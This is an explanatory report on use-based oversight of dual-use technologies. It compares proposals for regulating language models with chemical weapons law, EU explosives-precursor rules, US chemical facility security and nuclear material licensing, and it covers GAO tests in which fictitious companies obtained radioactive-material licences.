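# Use-based oversight of dual-use technologies and its application to deployed language models

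## What use-based oversight is

Use-based oversight governs a technology through rules on who may use it, for what purpose and in what setting. Regulators apply it mainly to dual-use technologies, meaning technologies, materials or knowledge with both legitimate and seriously harmful uses. Enriched uranium can fuel a power station or a bomb, and some industrial chemicals can go into ink or a weapon. Governments usually regulate the people who hold such things, through permits, limits on purpose, inspections and record-keeping, rather than banning them outright, because too many people need them. Similar controls now apply to some language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, and lawmakers disagree about how far to rely on these controls.

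### Dual use

The term "dual-use" has a narrow and a broad sense. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which wanted a word in the 1990s for technologies that underlay weapons of mass destruction but also had peaceful purposes. Export law has stayed close to that original meaning. EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can serve both civil and military purposes.

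Defining dual-use technologies as those with both civilian and military uses would leave out much of the harm people expect from AI, since fraud and extortion usually have nothing to do with the military. Righetti and Boulanin therefore prefer a broader definition, in which a technology has a good or at least harmless primary purpose and a potentially harmful secondary use that its developers did not intend. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) cites a different definition, by Kaffee and colleagues, that covers only "intentional, harmful reuse" and so would exclude accidents.

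Purposes also change after a technology leaves its developer. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on disaster-response technology, gives the example of a system designed to identify vulnerable people, which someone could later use to pick out easy targets. The paper concludes that an ethical assessment has to cover foreseeable later uses as well as the declared one. This complicates any rule that depends on purpose, because the purpose a buyer declares at the time of sale may later change.

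### Where a rule can attach

Every rule has a trigger, the fact that brings somebody under it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, sort proposals for AI law by their triggers and arrive at three types: use-based, model-based and entity-based. (They write of regulation. "Oversight" is a little wider, since it also takes in controls that companies impose by contract.)

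Use-based oversight applies depending on what people do with a technology, who they are and where they do it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is HB 1709, a bill that Texas legislators seriously considered until mid-March 2025. It covered AI systems whose decisions could have a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and healthcare, or to opportunities such as a job. Developers, distributors and business users of these systems (except small businesses) would have had to write risk management plans and algorithmic impact assessments.

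Model-based oversight applies to AI models based on their properties, such as measured capabilities or training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model). California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and a later amendment added a second condition, a computing cost of at least $100 million. The equivalent outside AI is a rule on the product itself, as in drug law, where the requirements apply primarily to a particular drug, whichever firm makes it.

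Entity-based oversight applies to the company. Many American financial institutions face different requirements depending on their size, and Ball and Ramakrishnan propose treating AI developers similarly. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one.

The condition that triggers a rule does not determine what the rule requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a statute could cover any developer that has trained at least one model using more than 10^26 operations, and then regulate that developer's internal governance and its defences against sabotage by staff. Most of the duties would concern the company, even though a model's training compute would trigger them.

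### One model, two users

A hospital's security team could use a language model to find exploitable flaws in the software that runs its patient records system, then repair them. An extortionist could use the same model to find flaws in the same software, break in, copy the records and demand money for keeping them private.

Both halves of this case have close counterparts in real events, though with different models. On the defending side, the hospital software supplier Epic Systems used Claude Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, to look for weaknesses in its own product. Epic had nearly 44 percent of the US market for acute care electronic health records in 2025. *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (Hook, 2026) reports that the model found ways attackers could potentially reach health data undetected, and that Epic paused some product development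 to install patches. Google similarly announced that its Gemini 4 Argon model had found a critical flaw in hospital software used worldwide (Bruce, 2026: *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*).

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. The agent automated reconnaissance, password harvesting and break-ins, and helped decide which data to take. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Google had caught criminal hackers who used a language model to discover a previously unknown security flaw, and had disrupted the operation before it did damage.

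Attackers and defenders may both need little skill. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, recounts using two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in a WordPress plugin that more than 40,000 websites use. He reported it, but someone else who found it the same way might not have.

The three triggers lead to very different results for these two users. A use-based rule could let the hospital test systems it is responsible for, if it keeps records and reports what it finds, and would forbid the extortionist's project altogether. But applying the rule in advance requires knowing which user is which, and both might word a request to check code for flaws in the same way.

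A model-based rule would apply before either the hospital or the extortionist used the model. The developer might have to measure how well the model finds flaws, and add safeguards if the result was alarming. Those safeguards would restrict both users equally unless the developer also built a way to tell them apart, which would be a form of use-based oversight.

An entity-based rule would not apply to either user. The duties would fall on the developer as an organisation, which might have to disclose major new capabilities at regular intervals or protect its systems from theft. A smaller developer with an equally capable model could fall below the spending threshold and have none of these duties.

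### Licences, use restrictions and operator duties

Regulators mostly use the same few tools, whatever the trigger. A licence is permission that someone must obtain before acting. A use restriction limits the purpose or setting of use, and it can apply to people who never sought a licence. An operator duty is a continuing obligation on whoever runs the technology, such as keeping records, training staff or reporting incidents.

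Oversight of nuclear power combines licensing with continuing duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that an American plant needs a site-specific operating licence and is then subject to continuous inspections, strict safety protocols and formal training for its operators. The licence is a single decision, although a regulator can attach conditions to it, while the operator's duties last as long as the plant does. HB 1709 relied on duties and would have required a bank to have a plan and an assessment, with no general requirement to get a permit first.

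Private companies use the same tools through contracts. Boston Dynamics, a robot maker, restricts use by forbidding its customers to weaponise its general-purpose robots. Righetti and Boulanin call such terms standard practice among major AI and robotics companies. The provider of a language model usually puts these terms in its usage policy, which states what customers may not do with the model.

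Anthropic's Project Glasswing comes close to a private licensing scheme, in which the company that sells the model, rather than a regulator, sets the conditions and decides who has met them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could search important software for flaws. It later reported that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and extended access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, each of which first had to meet its security requirements.

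A licence can apply to a use (permission to run a model in a hospital), to a model (permission to release it) or to a company (permission to develop advanced AI), so licensing is not the same as use-based oversight.

### From developer to end user

Several parties are usually involved between the training of a language model and the harm or benefit that results from its use. The developer trains the model. The provider, often the same company, offers access to the model or to a product that contains it. The deployer uses the system in its own work, and the end user types the request. In the Epic case, Anthropic was both developer and provider, Epic was the deployer, and the staff who ran the searches were the end users. If a start-up builds a note-taking product on another company's model and sells it to a hospital, the model's developer, the start-up, the hospital and the nurse who uses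 the product are four separate parties.

The developer in this chain knows most about how the model was made and how it performed in tests, while the hospital knows which patients and decisions are involved but may know little about the model. Only the deployer and the end user, at the far end of the chain, determine the purpose and setting of use. A use-based rule must therefore either apply to them directly or require someone earlier in the chain to find out how the model will be used and where.

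Whether a supplier can find out how a model is used depends heavily on how the model is delivered. With hosted access, the model stays on a company's servers and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. The provider can ask who its customers are, monitor their requests, refuse some of them and close accounts. In the extortion case, Anthropic banned the accounts as soon as it discovered the operation, developed an automated screening tool for similar activity and passed technical indicators to the authorities. But the criminal had already targeted at least 17 organisations by then, which shows the limits of this kind of oversight.

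With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training produces), and anyone can download them, alter them and run the model on their own machines. Meta's Llama models are a well-known example. The developer can attach licence terms that forbid certain uses, but it has no accounts to close, no record of requests and no way to recall the copies. Righetti and Boulanin note reports that both the American and the Chinese military use Llama models. Open weights also shorten the chain between developer and end user. An extortionist who downloads a model and runs it at home is provider, deployer and end user, and the only other party is the developer, who has no contact with him.

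Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a continuum because there are options between open and closed release. A developer can release a system in stages and watch for misuse between them, publish a version with reduced capabilities, or give access only to trusted researchers and organisations that accept specific terms.

### How the debate over AI took shape

The first prominent American proposals were to license models. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a bipartisan framework that would require developers of advanced models to hold a licence. Congress did not enact it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) describes how licensing could work for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A regulator could require a licence to assemble the computing hardware, train the model or deploy it. It could also grant one licence at the start and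 impose conditions throughout, including security against theft, tests for dangerous capabilities and monitoring after release. Smith warned against licensing deployment alone, because a rival state could steal a model from a poorly secured computing centre before deployment.

In 2024, California's legislature took up SB 1047, which also focused on models but would not have required a licence. Developers of models above the compute threshold would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", such as mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. They would also have had to be able to switch off models they directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

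Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI research lab Answer.AI, objected early to the bill. His submission, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024), compared a model to a word processor or a web browser, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody ever does harm with it. He asked legislators to regulate uses in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. In June, he argued in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024) that the law should cover whole systems rather than models. He later added an update saying that a California legislative committee had told him the bill's definitions had always been meant to cover systems. The bill also had prominent supporters, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who called it "a positive and reasonable step" for both safety and innovation in Fortune (2024).

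The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, and the Senate then approved the amended text by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he complained that the bill took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He also thought that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The veto was only partly a win for use-based oversight, though people often cite it as one. Newsom did not rule out rules for developers, and he wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that "safety protocols must be adopted".

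The slogan came a few months later as the title of Perault (2025), *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, published by the venture capital firm a16z. Perault argued that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer but has no special regime for how hammers are made. He thought compliance rules for model development would burden start-ups without protecting consumers. He mostly wanted to enforce existing law against fraud, discrimination and other harms, and to give prosecutors more training and resources. Both his proposal and HB 1709, which Texas legislators were considering in the same months, count as regulating use. His is much lighter, because HB 1709 would have imposed duties on businesses before any harm occurred.

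In July 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that the company should be the main trigger for oversight. In 2026, the US government issued orders restricting who may use particular models.

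## How chemical law separates permitted from prohibited purposes

Chemical law has distinguished between permitted and prohibited purposes for decades. Its central treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, entered into force in April 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, enforces it. Governments also have their own laws on toxic substances, explosives ingredients and security at chemical plants.

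### The general purpose criterion

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose rather than by a list of banned chemicals. Chlorine and phosgene, which armies used as weapons in the First World War, are also basic industrial materials, and no list could include a poison that nobody had invented yet.

Under this definition, any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and "the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". The same rule applies to precursors, the ingredients that react to form a toxic chemical. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. A chemical is toxic if it can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, whatever its origin or method of production. Munitions designed to release such chemicals count separately,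 so an empty gas shell is also a chemical weapon.

The permitted purposes are also broad. They include industry, farming, research, medicine and other peaceful activities, as well as protection against toxic chemicals (testing gas masks, for example). Armed forces may use toxic chemicals, such as poisonous rocket fuels, as long as they don't exploit the toxicity as a method of warfare. The last permitted purpose is law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

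The exception for law enforcement makes the legality of tear gas depend on the setting. By the end of 2024, 137 member states had declared that they held riot control agents, mainly tear gases. Their police may use these agents on a crowd, but Article I forbids using them as a method of warfare. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), visits to Ukraine confirmed CS, a common tear gas, in several battlefield samples.

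Intent is hard to prove, but the "types and quantities" test gives inspectors something they can measure. A laboratory that develops antidotes may need a few grams of nerve agent, but it has no use for a tonne. A paint factory has no use for any amount. Inspectors can use the test to rule out some innocent explanations, even though it doesn't prove intent.

### Schedules and thresholds

Under the criterion alone, inspectors would have to visit every plant that handles anything toxic, so the convention narrows the search by sorting the chemicals that worry governments most into three schedules. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025), a background paper for a UN conference, describes the schedules. Schedule 1 covers toxic chemicals with little or no peaceful purpose, developed or used primarily as weapons. Schedule 2 chemicals have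 certain legitimate uses but no large commercial production, while companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in large commercial quantities. Inspectors may also visit "other chemical production facilities", which make unscheduled organic chemicals and might be capable of making weapons materials.

The table combines the thresholds in the convention's Verification Annex with figures that the OPCW (2025) reported for 2024. The thresholds are annual amounts.

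| Category | Example | Declaration required above | Routine inspection above | Inspectable sites | Inspections in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g for research, medical or pharmaceutical work; any amount at a state's main facility | All declared facilities | 28 | 11 |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes | 229 | 42 |
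| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 374 | 10 |
| Other production facilities | Many ordinary organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,441 | 137 |

A state may hold at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Member states may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside the convention, and many governments also require export licences for precursors.

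### Thiodiglycol and chlorine under the rules

Suppose an ink manufacturer uses six tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a solvent for some inks and dyes that is also a precursor of sulphur mustard, a blister agent. Making ink is an industrial purpose, and six tonnes is a plausible amount for the firm's output, so its stock is legal. The firm must report to its national authority, which sends a declaration to the OPCW, because it uses more than one tonne, but it won't face routine inspections unless it uses more than ten.

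If the business grew and used fifteen tonnes a year, inspectors could visit and compare its purchases and stocks with its ink production. A firm that had bought forty tonnes but made only enough ink to use six would have trouble explaining the rest.

Suppose a small group buys 200 kilograms of thiodiglycol to make mustard gas. The amount is below the threshold, so nobody has to declare it to the OPCW and no routine inspection will find it. The thiodiglycol is still a chemical weapon, because the thresholds affect only what the OPCW checks and not what the convention bans.

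National authorities are responsible for catching private offenders, because the Chemical Weapons Convention binds states and relies on them to pass laws against such people. Britain passed the Chemical Weapons Act in 1996. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how Britain's national authority handles declarations, inspections and licensing. Some other countries have done less. Of the 24 states in a UN conference on a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, the OPCW counted 14 with comprehensive implementing laws, five with partial ones and five with none, including two that had not joined the convention.

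Chlorine is an even clearer case of a chemical whose status depends on its use. It isn't on any of the schedules, and because it isn't an organic chemical, a plant that makes only chlorine doesn't fall into the "other" category either. A waterworks can keep cylinders of chlorine without declaring them to the OPCW, but the same cylinders become chemical weapons if someone intends to drop them on a town.

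### Routine and challenge inspections

Routine inspections test whether a site's activities match its declaration. For a Schedule 2 site, the convention requires at least 48 hours' notice and normally limits the visit to 96 hours. Schedule 3 sites and other production facilities get at least 120 hours' notice and a visit of up to 24 hours. Inspectors look at records and equipment, check that the site isn't making Schedule 1 chemicals, and can take samples.

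The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries by the end of August 2025. It conducted 241 a year from 2015 to 2019. The annual number fell to about 80 in 2020 and 2021 during the pandemic, then recovered to 200 by 2024. In 2025 it was again 200, across 39 countries. The OPCW planned 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, but its Director-General warned that travel costs, insecurity and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from meeting the 2026 plan.

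At the 2024 pace, inspectors would visit a Schedule 1 facility about every two and a half years on average, a Schedule 2 site every five or six years, and a Schedule 3 site or other production facility less than once every thirty years. This is a sensible way to spend a limited budget if the schedules rank the danger correctly, but it means that oversight of most declared sites relies largely on trust.

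The 2024 inspection results suggest that the declarations are fairly rough. The OPCW recorded no "uncertainties", its term for serious unresolved questions about a site. But 11 of the 200 inspections raised issues that needed further attention, and in 108 the inspectors recommended that the country add information to its declarations. Declaration errors also led to three visits to sites that weren't inspectable. Inspectors took and analysed samples in only six inspections.

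Exporting and importing countries both declare transfers of scheduled chemicals, so the OPCW can compare their records. Of the 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals that were large enough to declare in 2023, 567, or about 70 percent, showed discrepancies. Most are probably bookkeeping differences, but having so many would make a real diversion difficult to spot.

Routine inspections mostly cover sites that a government has chosen to declare. If a member state suspects a violation elsewhere, the convention lets it demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" in any other member state. The accused state can't refuse, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection. On paper this is one of the strongest inspection powers in arms control, yet no state has ever used it. A request amounts to a public accusation, and if the inspectors found nothing,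 the accuser would be embarrassed and might have exposed its intelligence sources.

### Syria and the new nerve agents

Syria joined the convention in 2013, during its civil war, and declared a stockpile. International teams removed and destroyed more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents. By January 2016 the OPCW had verified the destruction of everything Syria had declared, but chemical attacks continued. As The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* pointed out, the war brought chlorine back to the battlefield for the first time since the First World War, even though Syria was now a party to the convention.

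In January 2026, OPCW investigators reported on one of these attacks, in Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. They found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one yellow pressurised cylinder, which hit a cave system and injured 35 people. An earlier OPCW fact-finding mission had identified the weapon as an industrial chlorine cylinder.

The general purpose criterion worked here as a legal standard, since the OPCW could call chlorine a weapon without anyone first amending a list. But it did little to prevent the attacks, partly because chlorine has so many ordinary uses that the convention doesn't track it. The larger problem was that the offender was a government, and the convention relies on governments to declare chemicals, admit inspectors and prosecute offenders. Throughout 2024 the Syrian government refused the OPCW's investigators access to the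 relevant locations.

Syria's declaration was also incomplete. Under questioning, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production facility, four research and development facilities and activities involving six more warfare agents. The OPCW wrote that the former authorities had tried "continually, but unsuccessfully" to mislead it. The attempts failed in the sense that OPCW staff never accepted the declaration as complete. But the staff couldn't find or destroy what Syria was hiding until after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024.

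In March 2026, 19 of 26 known problems with Syria's chemical weapons declaration were still unresolved, and more than 100 locations may have been involved in the weapons programme. OPCW staff went to a military base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but learned that someone had removed them in December and reportedly had them destroyed at a scrapyard. Teams later verified the destruction of 42 previously undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Member states had suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation in 2021. Eyon's *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (2026), written for the Syrian state news agency, reports that the Executive Council restored them by consensus in July 2026.

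A different weakness emerged in March 2018, when attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed. The agent wasn't on any schedule. Using it to poison people was clearly illegal under the general purpose criterion, but a laboratory making it had none of the specific duties that come with Schedule 1. In November 2019 the member states agreed to add Novichoks and some related agents to Schedule 1, the first change to the schedules since the convention began. The change took effect in June 2020.

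Another gap in the list appeared within months. In August 2020 someone poisoned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, and the OPCW's laboratories found a nerve agent that was similar to the newly listed ones but not itself on the list. Navalny survived the poisoning but died in prison in 2024. In February 2026 five European governments concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin that occurs naturally in a South American frog. When asked about this, the OPCW's Director-General said that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people through its toxicity is a chemical weapon, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory.

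The schedules are therefore bound to lag behind chemistry. The convention's ban doesn't depend on them, but the delay still matters for prevention because declarations and inspections are largely based on the schedules.

### Authorised uses and new uses

Domestic chemical law mostly concerns cancer, pollution and accidents rather than weapons, but some of it also works by controlling named uses. REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, has an authorisation list for substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer. After a listed substance's "sunset date", a company can't use it, or sell it for a use, unless the European Commission has authorised that use or the regulation exempts it, as it does small-scale scientific research.

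An applicant must describe the use, estimate how much of the substance workers and the environment will be exposed to, and analyse the alternatives. Expert committees at the European Chemicals Agency give opinions, and the Commission decides. The Commission can grant the authorisation if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled. Otherwise the benefits to society must outweigh the risk, and there must be no suitable alternative. Every authorisation has a review date. A customer that keeps to the conditions of its supplier's authorisation can rely on it, but must notify the agency.

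Deciding how narrowly to define a "use" has been a recurring problem. A consortium of suppliers obtained an authorisation for chromium trioxide, a carcinogen used in metal plating, that covered many customers with different workplaces. The EU's Court of Justice annulled much of it in April 2023, after the European Parliament challenged it over gaps in the evidence on workers' exposure. Separate applications from every plating shop would avoid that problem but would overwhelm the regulator. Later that year the Commission asked the agency to prepare a general restriction on such chromium compounds instead.

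Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, by contrast, existing uses of a chemical can usually continue, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can designate a use as a "significant new use". It considers the likely production volume and whether the use would change or increase people's exposure. Anyone who wants to make, import or process the chemical for that use must then notify the EPA at least 90 days in advance. The EPA reviews the risk and can restrict or forbid the use. Since 2016, companies have had to wait for the agency's decision before starting.

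American companies had stopped making some asbestos products, including vinyl-asbestos floor tiles, but no law prevented them from starting again. In a 2019 rule, the EPA designated these abandoned uses as significant new uses, so a company would need a review before resuming one.

Both systems account for purposes that change after a sale. REACH requires a new authorisation when a company's use falls outside the existing one. The American rule requires a notice, but only for new uses that the EPA has anticipated and designated. Both rely on companies to be open about their uses, which is reasonable to expect of a plating shop but not of someone who intends to poison people.

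### Explosives precursors

EU Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, covers chemicals that people can use to make homemade explosives. Several of them also have everyday uses, such as hydrogen peroxide, which is a bleach and a disinfectant. The regulation assumes that some buyers will lie, and it puts duties on sellers because they are often the last people to see a buyer before an attack.

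For the most sensitive chemicals, the regulation sets concentration limits. For example, members of the public can't buy, possess or use hydrogen peroxide above 12 percent unless their country runs a licensing system and grants them a licence, which can allow up to 35 percent. The authorities must first consider whether the applicant needs the chemical, whether a weaker product would do, how the applicant will store it, and any criminal record. A licence lasts at most three years. Some of the listed chemicals, such as the chlorates, aren't available to the public above the limit even with a licence.

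Businesses and professionals can still buy the stronger products, so the seller has to check that a buyer is eligible. It must ask for proof of identity, the company's name, address and line of business, and the intended use, and judge whether that use fits the business. Strong hydrogen peroxide, for example, would plausibly fit a swimming pool company but not a bookshop. The seller keeps these records for 18 months. It doesn't have to repeat the checks for a customer it has verified within the past year, unless a new order differs significantly from earlier ones.

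Sellers must also report suspicious transactions, including failed attempts to buy, within 24 hours of deciding that they are suspicious. The warning signs listed in the regulation include customers who can't explain what the chemical is for, want an unusual quantity or combination, refuse to show identification, or insist on unusual payment methods. The reporting duty also covers a second list of chemicals, including acetone, that anyone can buy without a licence. Significant thefts and losses must also be reported within 24 hours. Online marketplaces must have procedures for detecting suspicious transactions.

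These duties cover small purchases that fall below the Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds. But they rely on the judgement of shop staff, and a patient buyer with a believable story could probably get past them by spreading purchases over several shops.

### The lapse of American chemical facility security

Checks on buyers don't help if someone steals the chemicals or already works at the plant. The United States addressed this risk from 2007 through the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). The government selected sites mainly by the quantity and concentration of dangerous chemicals they held, so its requirements applied even to companies with legitimate purposes.

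*Chemical Security*, published in September 2026 by Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives the most detailed account of the programme and its end. The programme classed some 3,200 of about 45,000 American facilities with hazardous chemicals as high-risk. Each had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, on matters such as fencing, access control and cyber security. Inspectors, who were supposed to visit every two years, found unmonitored intrusion alarms, poor control over mislabelled chemicals and missing background checks. The government could order a site to correct failings.

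CFATS ended on 28 July 2023 because Congress let its legal authority expire. The House had voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate just before the summer break, according to Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023). The lapse left the country without a regulatory chemical security programme for the first time in 15 years, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*, which Murray wrote for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the agency that had run CFATS.

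CFATS had not returned by September 2026. Sites now decide what security they need, with some voluntary help from CISA, but that help has shrunk. CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025, and the agency stopped most of its on-site assessments. In his 2026 budget proposal, the president had proposed cutting $40.0 million and 178 posts, partly because CFATS had ended, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

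Companies told the GAO that the worst loss was the vetting of staff and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, which they can't consult themselves. CISA had vetted about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. The vetting cost about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or around $300,000 for each match. That is cheap if even one of the 13 was planning an attack, but being on the watchlist doesn't prove that anyone was, and nobody knows how many people the checks deterred from applying.

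Better evidence may never appear, because CISA has not assessed how the end of CFATS affected security and the GAO judged the surviving programme data too unreliable to analyse. The GAO recommended that CISA develop options for voluntary vetting and seek new legal authority if necessary. The Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, rejected the recommendation in August 2026, arguing that the programme's legal framework no longer existed.

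## How nuclear law licenses and inspects those who hold material

Nuclear law starts from a stricter presumption than chemical law. In the United States, nobody may build a reactor or hold most radioactive material without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), a federal agency, grants these licences or lets a state government do so. Applicants must say what they want the material for, and the licence limits them to that purpose. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments aren't diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. People who want licences for advanced AI often cite both systems as precedents.

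### Licences for radioactive material

A general licence takes effect without an application. It covers devices with small radioactive sources and built-in safety features, such as luminous exit signs, and anyone who buys such a device has permission to own it. A specific licence requires an application and a regulator's approval. Hospitals need one for some cancer-treatment machines, and construction companies need one for gauges that measure soil moisture and density.

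GAO's 2016 report *Nuclear Security* reported about 21,000 specific licences. The NRC administered about 2,900 of them, and "agreement states" administered the rest. These states license most materials themselves and must keep their programmes compatible with the NRC's. There were 39 agreement states by 2022.

The checks on a buyer depend on the quantity of radioactive material. The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories. Category 3 starts at an amount large enough to cause permanent injury, Category 2 at ten times that amount, and Category 1 at a thousand times. Before selling a Category 1 or 2 quantity, the seller must confirm the buyer's licence with the regulator, either directly or through an online system. A national database records each transfer by the end of the next business day, and employees need a background check before they can handle the material unescorted.

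None of this applies to Category 3. For these smaller transfers, the seller must make sure that the buyer has a licence, but asking for a copy is enough. These rules date from 1978.

### Three tests with fictitious companies

GAO has tested these controls three times by posing as a buyer. Kutz, Aloise and Cooney (2007), in *Nuclear Security*, described the first test to a Senate subcommittee. Investigators set up two companies that existed only on paper and sent nearly identical applications to the NRC and to an agreement state. An NRC examiner telephoned nine days later to ask for corrections, including a promise to bring the machines back to the company's office between jobs. The investigators made the promise even though the company had no office, and the licence arrived about four weeks after they applied.

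The investigators then altered the licence to remove the limit on quantity and faxed it to two suppliers. Both agreed to sell, and one offered twice as many machines as requested, with a volume discount. Together, the machines would have contained a Category 3 quantity of americium-241. The agreement state's examiner, however, said she would visit the office before granting a licence, so GAO withdrew that application.

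The NRC suspended specific licensing while it decided what to change. NRC (2007) played down the danger, comparing the radiation from the bomb GAO described to that from a CAT scan of the chest and stomach, but said the agency would now meet every new applicant for a specific licence. In 2008 the NRC dropped its "good faith presumption", under which examiners assumed that applicants were honest, and told its regional offices to visit all unknown applicants. Agreement states had to do the same from 2009.

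*Independent panel recommends tighter access to radioactive materials* (Government Executive, 2008) reports that the investigators had learned from the NRC's public guidance exactly which checks to expect. An independent panel therefore recommended reviewing what the agency published. Any licensing system faces this awkward trade-off, because honest applicants need that guidance too.

For the 2016 test, GAO set up three companies and rented empty premises for each. It did nothing to make them look like real businesses, because it wanted to see whether a site visit would expose them. Two regulators refused a licence. One had tried to verify the safety officer's work history, which GAO had invented, and the other wanted to see proper storage and accurate drawings first. The third accepted the investigators' assurances about what they would build and whom they would hire, and issued the licence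 at the end of the visit. GAO used the genuine licence with one seller and an altered copy with another, and got commitments to sell it two sources that together made up a Category 2 quantity.

White (2016), a health physicist at the NRC, replied that GAO had succeeded in only one case out of three. But the regulator that GAO fooled had been rated satisfactory in every area of its latest NRC performance review, while one of the two that refused had recently been under "heightened oversight" because of problems with its licensing staff. The NRC's reviews were evidently a poor predictor of which office would catch a fraud. The NRC responded with more training and, in 2019, stricter guidance for site visits.

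GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) describes a third test, in which investigators forged a licence instead of applying for one. They used it to order Category 3 material from two American vendors, and both shipped it. GAO refused each delivery so that the material went straight back. A foreign vendor was also willing to sell, but it first checked the licence with the state regulator, which recognised the forgery and called the FBI. American rules didn't require the vendor to check, and it lost a sale by doing so.

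| Report | Licence applications | Licences obtained | Attempted purchases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 2 | 1 | 2 American suppliers | Both agreed to sell |
| 2016 | 3 | 1 | 2 American vendors | Both agreed to sell |
| 2022 | None (forged licence) | None | 2 American vendors, 1 foreign vendor | Both American vendors shipped; the foreign vendor's check exposed the forgery |

Fictitious companies obtained two licences from five applications, and American sellers accepted the paperwork all six times. The numbers are small and GAO didn't choose a representative sample, so they aren't failure rates. But they suggest that site visits stop many fraudulent applicants, and that a paper licence offers little protection if the seller never checks with the regulator.

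### Why sellers still don't have to check

After the 2022 test, the NRC drafted a rule that would have required sellers to verify Category 3 licences. In March 2024 its commissioners split two to two on the rule, with the fifth seat vacant, and the NRC (2024) announced that it was "unable to reach a decision". A proposal to track Category 3 sources in the national database had also failed on a two-to-two vote in 2009. According to GAO, the NRC had taken no further action on verification by March 2026. It had also postponed work on features such as QR codes that would make licences harder to forge, and expected to finish that work in early 2027.

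NRC regulations require a seller to verify that the buyer's licence covers the type, form and quantity of material, but a forged licence can pass that check.

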